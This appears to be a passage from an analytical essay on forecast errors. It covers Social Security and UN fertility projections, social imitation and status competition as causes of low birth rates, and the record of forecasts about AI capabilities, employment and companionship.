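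Most of the interviewees said the actuaries valued consistency from year to year above accuracy in any one year. Some said that when a technical panel pushed hard for a change, the chief actuary, Stephen Goss, would sometimes make part of it and then offset it by changing an unrelated assumption, so that the overall result hardly moved. This was easy because the people choosing an assumption could see its effect on the trust funds as they chose it.

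This is testimony from unnamed people, mostly about mortality, and readers can't check it. But Blahous, one of the interviewees, publicly agreed that the forecasts were biased towards consistency (*The Social Security Trustees’ Projection Process*). He gave some ordinary reasons. People tend to keep believing what they believed last year. Trustees who cannot agree on a new figure in time sometimes keep the old one. And political appointees often defer to the career staff because they don't want to seem to be pushing an agenda.

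### The reply from the actuaries

Goss and his colleagues had answered earlier criticism in a 2013 note for the Social Security Administration. They wrote that they generally change their methods in "measured and incremental steps", partly because a large change from one report to the next could affect national policy. They rejected any suggestion of political bias and pointed out that the 2011 technical panel's recommendations, taken together, would have extended the trust funds' projected life by a year. Ignoring the panel therefore did not make the programme look healthier overall.

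In 2015 the actuaries replied specifically about mortality in another note for the Social Security Administration, arguing that forecasters cannot recognise a turning point until well after it has happened. Death rates among older Americans fell quickly from 1968 to 1982, slowly until 1999, and then quickly again, so projections based on recent years were bound to miss each change. The actuaries also objected that the study had measured life expectancy with different data from their own. This objection is weaker, because Kashin and colleagues had repeated their demographic analysis with the agency's data and found no important differences.

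Blahous accepted the study's factual findings but doubted that consistency bias had caused the main errors. He blamed the recession, which reduced payroll tax revenue, and noted that the CBO had been further off before the recession. This is a reasonable defence of the financial forecasts but is less relevant to the demographic ones, since Kashin and colleagues found that errors about life expectancy began years before the recession. They also report that the CBO's model took its demographic forecasts from the actuaries, which would make it a poor independent check on them.

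### Inertia or optimism

Falling fertility and longer lives both make Social Security more expensive, so a forecaster who is slow to accept either trend will make the programme's finances look too healthy, even without meaning to. To distinguish slowness from a preference for good news, we need cases where the trend improved the finances, because only a slow forecaster would be too pessimistic in those cases.

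On at least two occasions, the trustees were also slow to revise their projections when the news was good for the programme's finances. After 1982 life expectancy among older women rose more slowly than before, but the trustees kept projecting rapid gains in their 1982 and 1987 reports and so overestimated the cost of women's pensions. Between 2017 and 2022 applications for disability benefits fell well below their 2007 level, but the trustees did not lower their long-run rate of new disability awards from 4.8 to 4.5 per thousand workers until 2024 (Social Security Administration 2024).

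The trustees were also more pessimistic than their advisers about wages. Blahous notes that three panels in a row recommended assuming faster wage growth, which would have improved the projected finances, and that the trustees were right to reject the advice.

*Social Security's Reality Check* (Munnell, 2026) argues that the trustees deliberately smoothed their projections. Alicia Munnell, an adviser at Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, calculates that the year's bad news alone would have raised the deficit by 0.81% of payroll, but more favourable assumptions about productivity and mortality limited the rise to 0.60%. She thinks the trustees were looking for offsets and finds the case for both changes weak. This resembles the practice that the interviewees described. But the trustees attribute the mortality change to new data, and they let the deficit rise by more than half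 a percentage point, so if they were trying to keep the result steady, they did not succeed.

Overall, the evidence for inertia is fairly good, and the evidence that anyone deliberately kept fertility high is weak.

### Reasons to revise slowly

Some slowness is sensible. The American TFR fell to 1.7 in 1976, and a forecast that treated this as the new long-run level would have been too low for the next three decades. The rate rose to 2.1 by 1990, largely because women in their thirties had more children, and stayed between about 2.0 and 2.1 until 2007. When fertility fell again, the trustees could point to a recent recovery in their own country. Extending recent trends also did worst in the back-test of fertility models, which is another good reason not to revise long-run forecasts to match each year's figure.

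Kashin and colleagues reply that a good forecaster should adjust at least slightly to any new information. They are right, but the size of the adjustment should depend on how much of each year's change is noise. A forecaster could reasonably ignore two years of low fertility, but by 2023 the TFR had been falling in most years since 2007, which made it much harder to justify keeping the assumed long-run level at 2.00.

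The trustees also seem to have believed in the tempo effect. During the pandemic they expected couples to postpone births from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 through 2026, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that they forecast a TFR of only 1.54 for 2021. Someone who simply wanted high birth rates would have had no reason to predict such a deep dip. The actual rate was 1.66, and by 2024 it had fallen to 1.60, with no sign of the expected catch-up.

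### Evidence that would separate the explanations

For most of the 2010s, forecasters with no stake in Social Security made the same mistake, so the program's finances are unlikely to be the cause. The UN also expected American fertility to recover, and the technical panels recommended assuming a rate higher than the one at the time. The panels are weaker evidence than the UN, because they started from the trustees' figures and may have been reluctant to move far from them.

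In 2023, the Census Bureau projected a slow decline instead of a recovery. In 2024 and 2025, the trustees still predicted a rise to 1.90. They corrected their forecast in 2026, about three years after the Bureau, and then only partly. This delay is the best evidence that something particular to the trustees slowed them down. It doesn't show that the lower forecasts are right, since nobody yet knows what American fertility will be in 2050.

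Kashin and colleagues found much less bias in the forecasts of legal immigration, where the actuaries have less discretion because they largely follow the annual level set by Congress. This fits the researchers' view that bias comes in through judgement. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a number fixed by law is easier to predict.

The agency could settle more of this by changing its procedures. Kashin and colleagues suggest asking experts for each assumption before they know how it would affect the trust funds. If the experts then chose lower fertility than the trustees publish, the finances would probably be influencing the trustees' choice. The agency could also publish what its model produces before anyone adjusts it. According to the Concord Coalition's *Has the Baby Boom Gone Bust?*, the trustees made an ad hoc adjustment to the model's preliminary results in an earlier projection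 to reach exactly two births per woman. The size and direction of such adjustments over many years would show how much of the forecast came from judgement.

Routine checks of past forecasts would also help. Warshawsky, commenting on the 2015 study for the Mercatus Center, noted that most pension plans regularly compare results with each of their assumptions, but that the Social Security Administration did not. The trustees did publish some comparisons of recent income and spending with earlier forecasts, but these do not show which assumption was wrong.

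### The UN and its member states

The UN Population Division belongs to an organisation of governments, some of which may not like to read that their populations will shrink. As the Population Reference Bureau observed, the old assumption that fertility in every country would return to replacement level avoided this problem.

Deference to governments does not explain the UN's forecasts well. If UN demographers had been trying to please governments in Europe and East Asia, they could have copied the official national forecasts, which were often lower than the UN's. Applying one rule to all countries protects an international body from arguments about special treatment, which may have made the UN slow to abandon the rule. This is a plausible guess, but I know of no direct evidence for it.

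### South Korea's fertility target

A government that has promised to raise the birth rate may put its forecasters in an awkward position, because a low forecast implies that the policy will fail. Starting in 2006, South Korea adopted three five-year plans that aimed for a total fertility rate of 1.5 by 2020. The rate that year was 0.84, according to Yun, Kim and colleagues in *Birth Rate Transition in the Republic of Korea*.

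Statistics Korea does not seem to have copied the target into its projections. Its 2010-based medium variant still had a TFR below 1.5 in 2022, two years after the target date for reaching that level. Predictions of a recovery also continued after the target had failed. Yun and colleagues report a projection, made after the government had revised its goals, in which fertility rises to 1.21 by 2050.

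The target may still have had an indirect effect, if forecasters assumed that some of the new spending on families would work. Researchers could test this by checking whether projected long-run fertility changed when the government changed its goals, or whether forecasts overestimate births more in countries with fertility targets than in similar countries without them.

### Are long-range projections ideological?

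Gilman's charge is broader than any of these. He thinks long-range projections are ideological and mostly express present-day fears, especially about race and about women's choices. He traces this to the origins of demography in nineteenth-century France, where the elite worried about falling behind Germany. Jacques Bertillon, a leading French demographer, founded a group in 1896 to lobby for more births, and Gilman links Bertillon's positions to a 1920 law that restricted contraception and abortion.

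This history shows that politics influenced which questions demographers studied, but it is much weaker evidence about why a modern forecast is too high or too low. Official forecasters in low-fertility countries mostly predicted too many births, whereas someone who feared population decline might exaggerate it to alarm the public. Gilman's other examples include demographers who failed to foresee the baby boom and writers who warned of overpopulation when American births were already falling. If ideology can explain errors in either direction, it doesn't help us predict whether the next forecast will be too high or too low.

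Gilman's advice to ask where each assumption came from is more useful. Unlike the UN's original 2.1, the trustees' 2.00 came from an average of the country's own past rates, which is a debatable choice but has some evidence behind it. Gilman also reports that the UN has cut its projection of Nigeria's population in 2100 from about 800 million to 477 million. He takes such revisions as a sign that the numbers are only stories, but they could equally mean that UN demographers change their forecasts when they get new data.

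## Status and imitation in decisions about children

The UN's equation for low-fertility countries has no term for what couples see other couples doing. But if most families in a neighbourhood pay for tutoring, parents who want their child to keep up will feel they have to pay too, and may decide they can afford only one child. A woman whose friends have no children may also find it easier to imagine not having any herself.

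When people's choices depend on one another, a small change can grow. Suppose higher rents would by themselves lower average family size by 0.1 children. Suppose also that couples copy half of any change they see around them. The first fall then causes a second of 0.05, a third of 0.025, and so on:

total change = initial change ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the share of a change in other people's family size that couples copy. If b is 0.5, the total fall is 0.2, twice what the rents alone would have caused. If b is 0.8, the total fall is 0.5. Economists call this amplification a social multiplier.

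A forecaster who has only a country's past TFR sees the first fall of 0.1 but cannot know b. The UN's equation treats such a fall as random and, if the TFR is now below the long-run level, projects a slow return to it. The forecast includes the later falls only after they have happened. A method that learns from many countries, like the neural network in the back-test, could detect the pattern if it had occurred elsewhere before, but not if the influence was new or stronger than in the past.

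### Competition through schooling in South Korea

About three-quarters of South Korean pupils receive some private tuition, many of them at evening cram schools called hagwons. The average family spends 9.2% of its income per child on education, although most children attend public schools. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) treats much of this spending as status competition. Parents want their child to do well compared with other children, so when one family spends more, others have to spend more to keep up.

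Kim and colleagues used curfews to test whether families affect one another in this way. Korean provinces had ordered hagwons to close at 10 or 11 p.m., but not all in the same year. Only about 15% of students attended that late, and few of them came from poorer families. The study covered families with children in middle school between 2009 and 2015. Where a curfew led the richest 15% to spend less on tuition, families with below-average incomes cut back too, although the curfew hardly affected their own children. When the rich spent 10% less, the share of poorer families' budgets that went to tuition fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of around 6%.

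The estimate is imprecise. Provinces tended to change their curfews at about the same time, and when the economists controlled for other differences between years, the effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. Some of the effect could also come from prices, if hagwons lowered their fees when richer customers left.

The economists then built a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on each. The satisfaction they get from their children is

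φ(*n*) × log(*h* − χ*H*)

Here φ(*n*) rises with the number of children, but each extra child adds less. The child's future skills and earning power are *h*, and *H* is the average for the top 15% of children. The strength of the status motive is χ (chi). If χ is zero, parents care only about how well their own child does.

In this formula, the value of a little more education is proportional to 1 ÷ (*h* − χ*H*). Kim and colleagues estimate χ at 0.078, so if *H* is 5, the amount subtracted from the child's level, *h*, is 0.39. The status motive then makes extra education worth about 8% more for a child whose own level is 5, and 64% more for a child at level 1. Poorer parents therefore feel the most pressure to spend, and they have fewer children because they have to spend the money again on each additional child.

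Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 756 couples from a long-running household survey, limited to couples where the woman was born between 1970 and 1975. They then set χ to zero to estimate what these couples would have done without the status motive.

| | With status motive | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Children per couple | 1.92 | 2.45 |
| Childless couples, poorest fifth | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Spending per child, poorest fifth | 13.6% of income | 5.0% |
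| Spending per child, richest fifth | 10.2% of income | 6.3% |

In the model, fertility is 28% higher without the status motive, but this figure depends a good deal on how the economists set the model up. Kim and colleagues put it at 15% in an April 2022 draft and at 16% in another version, *Status Externalities and Low Birth Rates in Korea*. The curfew evidence covers only spending. Most parents of middle-school pupils had already had all their children, so the economists could not measure an effect on births and used the model to estimate it.

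The model fits an unusual feature of South Korea, where the richest fifth of these couples had 2.03 children on average and the poorest fifth 1.80. In most countries, richer people have fewer children, and the model produces that pattern too when it leaves out the status motive. This is only modest support for the model, because the economists chose its parameters partly to match the Korean pattern.

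The model is less useful for explaining why South Korean fertility fell so far. The couples in the sample had nearly two children each, whereas the TFR of 0.72 in 2023 came from younger women, many of them unmarried, and the model leaves out marriage. A status motive of constant strength would keep fertility low but would not make it fall. Competition over education already worried the government enough in 1980 that it banned private tutoring (the ban was later ruled unconstitutional). For status to explain the decline, the competition must have become more intense or harder to afford, and Kim and colleagues do not estimate how it changed over time.

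It is also unclear where the competition comes from. In a second version of the model, parents don't care about rank itself but want their child to win one of a limited number of university places. A 10% tax on private education, such as tutoring, raises fertility by 2.9% in the main model but lowers it by 0.5% in the second. A forecaster who was sure that status mattered could still be wrong about whether the tax would raise or lower fertility.

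### The low-fertility trap

Imitation may also work between generations. People who grow up among small families may come to see this as normal, have few children themselves, and pass on an even smaller ideal family size. *The Low Fertility Trap Hypothesis* (Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa, 2006) proposed this as one part of a trap that might keep European birth rates falling.

The hypothesis has two other parts. One is arithmetic, because fewer births now mean fewer potential mothers in thirty years, which reduces the number of births but not the TFR. The other is economic. Young people who grew up in comfortable homes with few siblings expect a high standard of living. But an ageing population raises pension costs and perhaps slows growth, so they may doubt that they can afford both that standard and children.

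The main evidence on ideals came from a 2001 survey in which young women in German-speaking countries gave an average ideal family size of 1.7 children, while the ideal in most of Europe was still about two. Births had dropped earlier in Germany and Austria than elsewhere, and these women had grown up during the drop. Maria Rita Testa and Leonardo Grilli used the same survey to compare regions of the European Union. People aged 20 to 39 were more likely to want a small family in regions where people aged 40 to 60 had fewer children, especially where the older group had averaged fewer than 1.5. But this was a single survey, and other features of a region, such as religion or housing, could have influenced both generations.

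Lutz and colleagues wrote "Nobody knows!" about whether fertility would recover or continue to fall. They objected that official projections assumed, without giving a theory, that the decline would end. For decades, each generation of women in Italy and Austria had fewer children than the one before. The UN projected that family size there would now rise almost as fast as it had fallen, and even the low variants of the official projections did not continue the decline.

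Events since then have partly supported the hypothesis. Most of the recoveries from a TFR below 1.5 were temporary. Kishenin and colleagues report that in several East Asian populations more people now want only one child. In China, the share of young women who want no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023, according to survey results that the journalist Derek Thompson quotes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. A rise that large in eleven years may partly reflect changes in how the survey was done, but even half of it would be remarkable.

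Kishenin and colleagues think a trap has become much more likely, because fertility has fallen faster since the early 2010s and later births explain only part of the decline. But they define a trap by its result, which is fertility that stays below about 1.25 to 1.30 children per woman. Fertility could stay that low because housing stayed expensive, even if small families had no effect on how many children the next generation wanted. Evidence that small families do have this effect would have to show that people wanted fewer children after families got smaller, and that births then fell further as a result.

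The record of individual countries is less favourable. Lutz and colleagues feared it might already be too late to reverse the trend in the German-speaking countries, and thought young people in France and the Nordic countries still saw children as part of the life they wanted. But in the 2010s Germany was one of the few rich countries where fertility clearly rose, while it fell steeply in all the Nordic countries. A forecast based on the ideals of 2001 would have predicted the wrong direction for Germany and the Nordic countries.

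### Thresholds

Forecasters might still make such mistakes even if they had very good answers from people about what they want and what would change their minds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a reason. In its model, a person's threshold is the number of other people who must do something before that person will do it too.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one rioter and joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 people riot.

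Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there, because the next two people would each join only after seeing two rioters. The number of rioters falls from 100 to 1, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference no survey would detect.

The general rule is

share acting next = F(share acting now)

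where F gives the share of people whose threshold is at or below a given level. The process stops when the two shares are equal. To predict where that happens, a forecaster needs the whole distribution of thresholds, and an average is not enough.

Granovetter suggested applying the model to the spread of birth control in Korean villages and to the decision to go to college. It could also apply to stopping at one child. Fertility surveys usually record how many children women want or expect, but not how their answers would change if half their friends stopped at one. Two countries with the same survey results could therefore have quite different birth rates. Surveys of this kind misled Japan's forecasters in the 1980s.

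The example exaggerates the problem for a whole country, though. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that Granovetter's people always act exactly when their threshold is reached. They instead gave each person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the crowd nears that threshold. With an average error rate of only about 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because somebody usually acts early and fills the gap between thresholds. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so the birth rate of a country with millions of couples is very unlikely to depend on one of them.

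Randomness can also make forecasting harder. In a group where nobody is willing to go first, a few chance actions can set off a change that the thresholds alone would have prevented. A norm that has been stable for decades may then change quickly. How much this matters for births is unclear, because neither paper measures anyone's threshold for having children.

### Falling partnership rates and smartphones

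Much of the recent decline in births may come from fewer people forming couples. Burn-Murdoch (2026), in the *Financial Times* article *Why Birth Rates Are Falling Everywhere All at Once*, calls this the main cause today, ahead of couples having fewer children. This explanation fits East Asia well, where few people have children outside marriage. Forming a couple also depends on other people, since someone who wants to marry needs to meet someone else who does.

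The article's more disputed claim is that smartphones sped up the decline. Burn-Murdoch found that birth rates dropped in one country after another soon after smartphones and fast mobile internet arrived. Phones could have this effect in at least two ways. People who spend their evenings on a phone may meet fewer potential partners, which would lower births even if nobody imitated anyone. Phones may also show people other ways to live.

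Fernández-Villaverde favours the second explanation. In the interview with Thompson, he ranks changing social norms, probably spread by social media and phones, as the most important cause of the worldwide decline. He thinks these changes matter most where wives are expected to do nearly all the housework, as in South Korea and much of Latin America, because young women there can now see that couples elsewhere live differently. The idea long predates smartphones. The demographers Rosero-Bixby and Casterline describe theories in which new ideas about family size spread through communication and transport networks, partly independently of economic conditions.

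Burn-Murdoch's best-known evidence is a chart that aligns countries by the year smartphones took off. XYZ's *Are smartphones the main cause of the fertility crisis?* explains that he dated the takeoff from Google searches for mobile apps, so the starting year differs between countries. This is an advantage because a single worldwide event, such as the 2008 financial crisis, would not match all the dates. But countries did not adopt smartphones at random. People may have started searching for apps as their incomes rose or as more of them moved to cities, and both could also lower the birth rate.

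Cohen and Tennant (2026), in *Are smartphones really to blame for declining birth rates?*, object that fertility was falling long before smartphones existed. This is true, but the earlier fall doesn't settle what caused the later one. In a video about the article, Burn-Murdoch says that birth rates in high- and middle-income countries were stable or close to it from the 1980s to the early 2000s, and then declined steeply.

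Japan fits the hypothesis less well. Its TFR recovered between 2005 and 2015, the decade in which smartphones arrived. Germany's also rose in the 2010s, and South Korea's has risen since 2023, although young Koreans still use smartphones. Smartphones could still have lowered births in all three countries if other factors outweighed their effect. But a forecaster who relied on smartphone adoption would have predicted the wrong direction each time. Comparing districts of one country that got fast mobile internet in different years would be a better test than comparing countries, because the districts would share laws and much of their culture.

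### Housing, work and contraception

Other explanations for low fertility do not depend on imitation. According to a published summary of Burn-Murdoch's article, housing costs explain up to half of the decline in the United States and the United Kingdom. Lutz and colleagues noted that house prices had already outpaced incomes in most EU countries by the early 2000s. Fernández-Villaverde places housing last among four causes, partly because it has not become expensive everywhere. His second cause is the growth of shop and office work, which lets young women earn their own living and turn down a bad marriage. The third is the longer and more expensive education that a middle-class life now requires.

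Contraception and paid work explain a fall from six children to two better than a fall from two to one. Americans in 2000 already had plenty of contraception and worked mostly in services, as Fernández-Villaverde points out, but their fertility has fallen a good deal since then. Colombia's TFR is about 1.1, and he told Thompson that, if asked in 2001, he would have expected it to be 1.7 or 1.8 by 2026.

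These causes and imitation can work together, which makes them hard to separate. High rents may lead a few couples to wait, and their friends may then feel less need to hurry. If a group of friends in London all have fewer children than their parents did, they may have influenced one another, or high rents may have affected them all. The Korean curfews were useful because they changed what some families spent and left others almost untouched. For births, researchers need something similar that changes one group's family size and not their neighbours'. According to Kim and colleagues, Pauline Rossi and Yun Xiao studied this question in China and found that families had sizeable effects on one another.

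### Did demographers neglect status?

Researchers wrote about social comparison and fertility long before the Korean model. In 1966 the economist Richard Easterlin argued in the journal *Demography* that the living standards people grow up with affect how many children they have. A 2004 study of Japan, which Lutz and colleagues cite, described how attitudes to marriage and behaviour change each other. In 2013 Thomas Anderson and Hans-Peter Kohler connected South Korea's "education fever" to its low birth rate. The charge of neglect is therefore unfair to the field as a whole, but fairer to the main forecasting models, since both the UN and the Global Burden of Disease projections leave out status and imitation.

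Easterlin's theory led him to forecast a new baby boom in the 1990s, which did not happen. He thought couples compare the income they expect with the standard of living in their parents' home, and have more children when the comparison is favourable. He also thought people born in a small generation would face less competition for jobs and so earn more. Since few babies were born in the 1970s, he expected that generation to earn more and have more children.

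The fertility rebound that Easterlin predicted did not come. Lutz and colleagues compared the incomes of people aged 25 to 34 with those of people aged 45 to 54 in Britain, Sweden and Japan, and found that in all three countries the younger group was further behind in the 1990s than in the 1970s. They kept Easterlin's idea about aspirations, dropped the part about small generations, and concluded that fertility might keep falling. So a theory of social comparison can support a forecast of either a rebound or a decline, depending on what the forecaster assumes about young people's incomes.

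None of these works contains a back-test in which adding status or imitation improved a fertility forecast. Researchers could test whether this works by adding data available in 2006 on tutoring costs, ideal family size and the share of young people living as couples to one of the models that forecast the next fifteen years from past fertility alone. They would have to choose the measures carefully, because they already know that fertility fell in South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, where parents spend heavily on education. Including tutoring costs would probably make a model look good for that reason alone. A real forecast would also have to predict future tutoring costs, which may be no easier than predicting births.

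Japan's official forecasters did something similar in 1997, when they began to base their projections on marriage. Much of any social influence on births would have to act through marriage. Their long-run forecast improved but was still too high. The forecast covered women who were still teenagers, so the forecasters had to guess how many would marry.

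## The record of forecasts about AI's social effects

Demographers can score fertility forecasts because registrars count births every year and some statistics offices have been forecasting the fertility rate for half a century. Nobody has a comparable record for AI's social effects. Most scored AI forecasts are about what the systems will be able to do, such as how many of a set of mathematics problems the best model will solve by a given date. These are easy to check once a model has taken the test. A forecast that people will turn to AI for company, or that firms will hire fewer graduates, may take many years to come true or fail, and many things besides AI affect the result.

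### Forecasts of what AI can do

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress, especially the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

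The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% on it by the end of 2026, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

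Other forecasters had done well on the same benchmark over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on one of cybersecurity. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on its panel expected models to reach only 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. The groups were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but early accuracy didn't guarantee later accuracy, as was also true of fertility forecasts.

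Todd explains his errors by saying that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend. His hedge was reasonable at the time, much as it was reasonable for demographers to expect some recovery in births.

People do not always underestimate AI. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and about six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress, overestimated the pace. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to roughly 75%.

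A website that grades well-known predictions gives almost the opposite picture from Todd's. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, all because the forecasters expected too much too soon. The misses included claims that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. However, the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and the people who make them tend to expect a lot from AI.

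### Revenue as a measure of adoption

One measure in Todd's scoring, revenue, depends on what people do with AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of technical progress but underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of the year, which now looks too high.

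Revenue partly measures adoption, because customers must think AI is worth paying for. But it also depends on prices and on how heavily the biggest customers use the systems. A software company that runs AI agents all day may spend as much as thousands of ordinary subscribers, so revenue can rise quickly while most people's habits hardly change. Revenue also does not show what effects AI had on customers, such as whether a company hired fewer people.

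### Two early forecasts about jobs

*The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine features of each job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of the study's 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and Frey and Osborne counted anything above 70% as high risk.

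Frey and Osborne wrote that occupations accounting for nearly half of all jobs could potentially be automated over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs actually would be automated. Wages, regulation and public resistance would all affect that number, and their model left them out. Many people still took the result as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

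As an employment forecast, Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" (2013) has done badly so far. The US had about 136 million payroll jobs in 2013 and more than 155 million by the mid-2020s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the paper's claim was about which jobs could be automated, and that is much harder to test, because a job can be automatable for years before anybody automates it.

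The estimate also depended heavily on treating each occupation as a unit. A bookkeeper whose calculations a computer could do may also spend much of the week talking to clients. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at individual workers' tasks and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk.

The ranking of occupations may turn out to be the weakest part of Frey and Osborne's forecast. Their model gave accountants a 94% probability of automation and graphic designers 8%. In 2013 it seemed safe to assume that computers would learn creative work among the last. Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) that Goldman Sachs now sees AI weighing on jobs in fields including graphic design.

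In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. This forecast was also about capabilities, but the advice only made sense if hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists.

Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, although regulators had by then cleared more than 700 AI models for use in the field. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals may order more scans if each one takes less time. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly about radiology and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. By September 2026 he had conceded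 that the job forecast was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026).

Being wrong only about timing does not fully excuse a forecast. Someone who gave up a career in radiology in 2016 would have missed at least ten years of strong demand. Japan's forecasters could have used the same excuse for their predicted recovery in births, since the rate rose a little after 2005.

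### The US labour market in 2026

The latest American figures are compatible with anything from almost no effect of AI on employment to a fairly large one.

HRD America reports in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. That is low by historical standards, so it is very unlikely that AI has caused mass job losses so far. But the rate only counts people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed, and one who stays at university to avoid a bad job market is usually not counted at all. Even when employers create few jobs, unemployment can stay low if retirement or lower immigration reduces the number of people looking for work.

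*1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found white-collar employment to be 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

The figure of 1.5 million is the difference between actual employment and an extrapolated trend. White-collar hiring before the pandemic may have been unusually strong, in which case the trend overstates the shortfall. The timing also makes AI a doubtful cause of the initial slowdown, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates had been rising for about a year, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily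 during the pandemic. AI could still have prolonged a slowdown that began for other reasons.

Of these figures, only the layoff count is based on companies naming AI as the cause. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Some executives may credit AI rather than admit that sales are weak, and others may avoid mentioning AI because it would upset their staff. The count also leaves out people who were never hired, and the white-collar gap is in hiring. Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend, so AI's net effect on employment could be positive for now.

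More detailed comparisons do not settle the question either. Murphy and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who found large falls in entry-level hiring in occupations especially exposed to AI. Comparing occupations is better than looking at the national total, because interest rates affect all of them to some extent. But Murphy and colleagues note that wages for these workers rose. If weaker demand from employers were the only cause, wages should have fallen, so fewer people may have been applying.

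In 2025, Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public for predictions about the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030, but only a small fall in the share of people in the labour force, about as large as an ageing population would cause anyway. They expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in the usual medium-term forecasts. The experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so a good record of forecasting capabilities would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

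Today's figures are also consistent with both camps that Tawil describes in the debate about AI and jobs. "The alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly a decade, while "the patient" expect slower change, with AI replacing some work and complementing the rest. Either camp might expect roughly the modest shortfall in hiring seen in 2026.

### The expert panel on work and companionship

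The best collection of forecasts about AI's social effects is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The panel began with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, and the institute also asks superforecasters and the public the same questions. For many questions, each person gives a median forecast, which they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome.

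The table shows the typical expert's median forecast for two measures of what Americans do with AI.

| Measure | Figure shown to panellists | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% in late 2024 | 8% | 18% | Not asked |
| Adults who use AI for companionship at least once a day | 6% in July 2025 | 10% | 15% | 30% |

The experts disagree a great deal. The middle half of their forecasts runs from 9% to 30% for work in 2030 and from 16% to 40% for companionship in 2040. Superforecasters' expectations about work were similar. The public expects slower change, with medians of 10% for work in 2030 and, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 20% for companionship in 2040. (The report's highlights give the expert forecast for work in 2030 as 80%, but this seems to be a mistake, because the panel's paper and a later page of the report both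 give 18%.)

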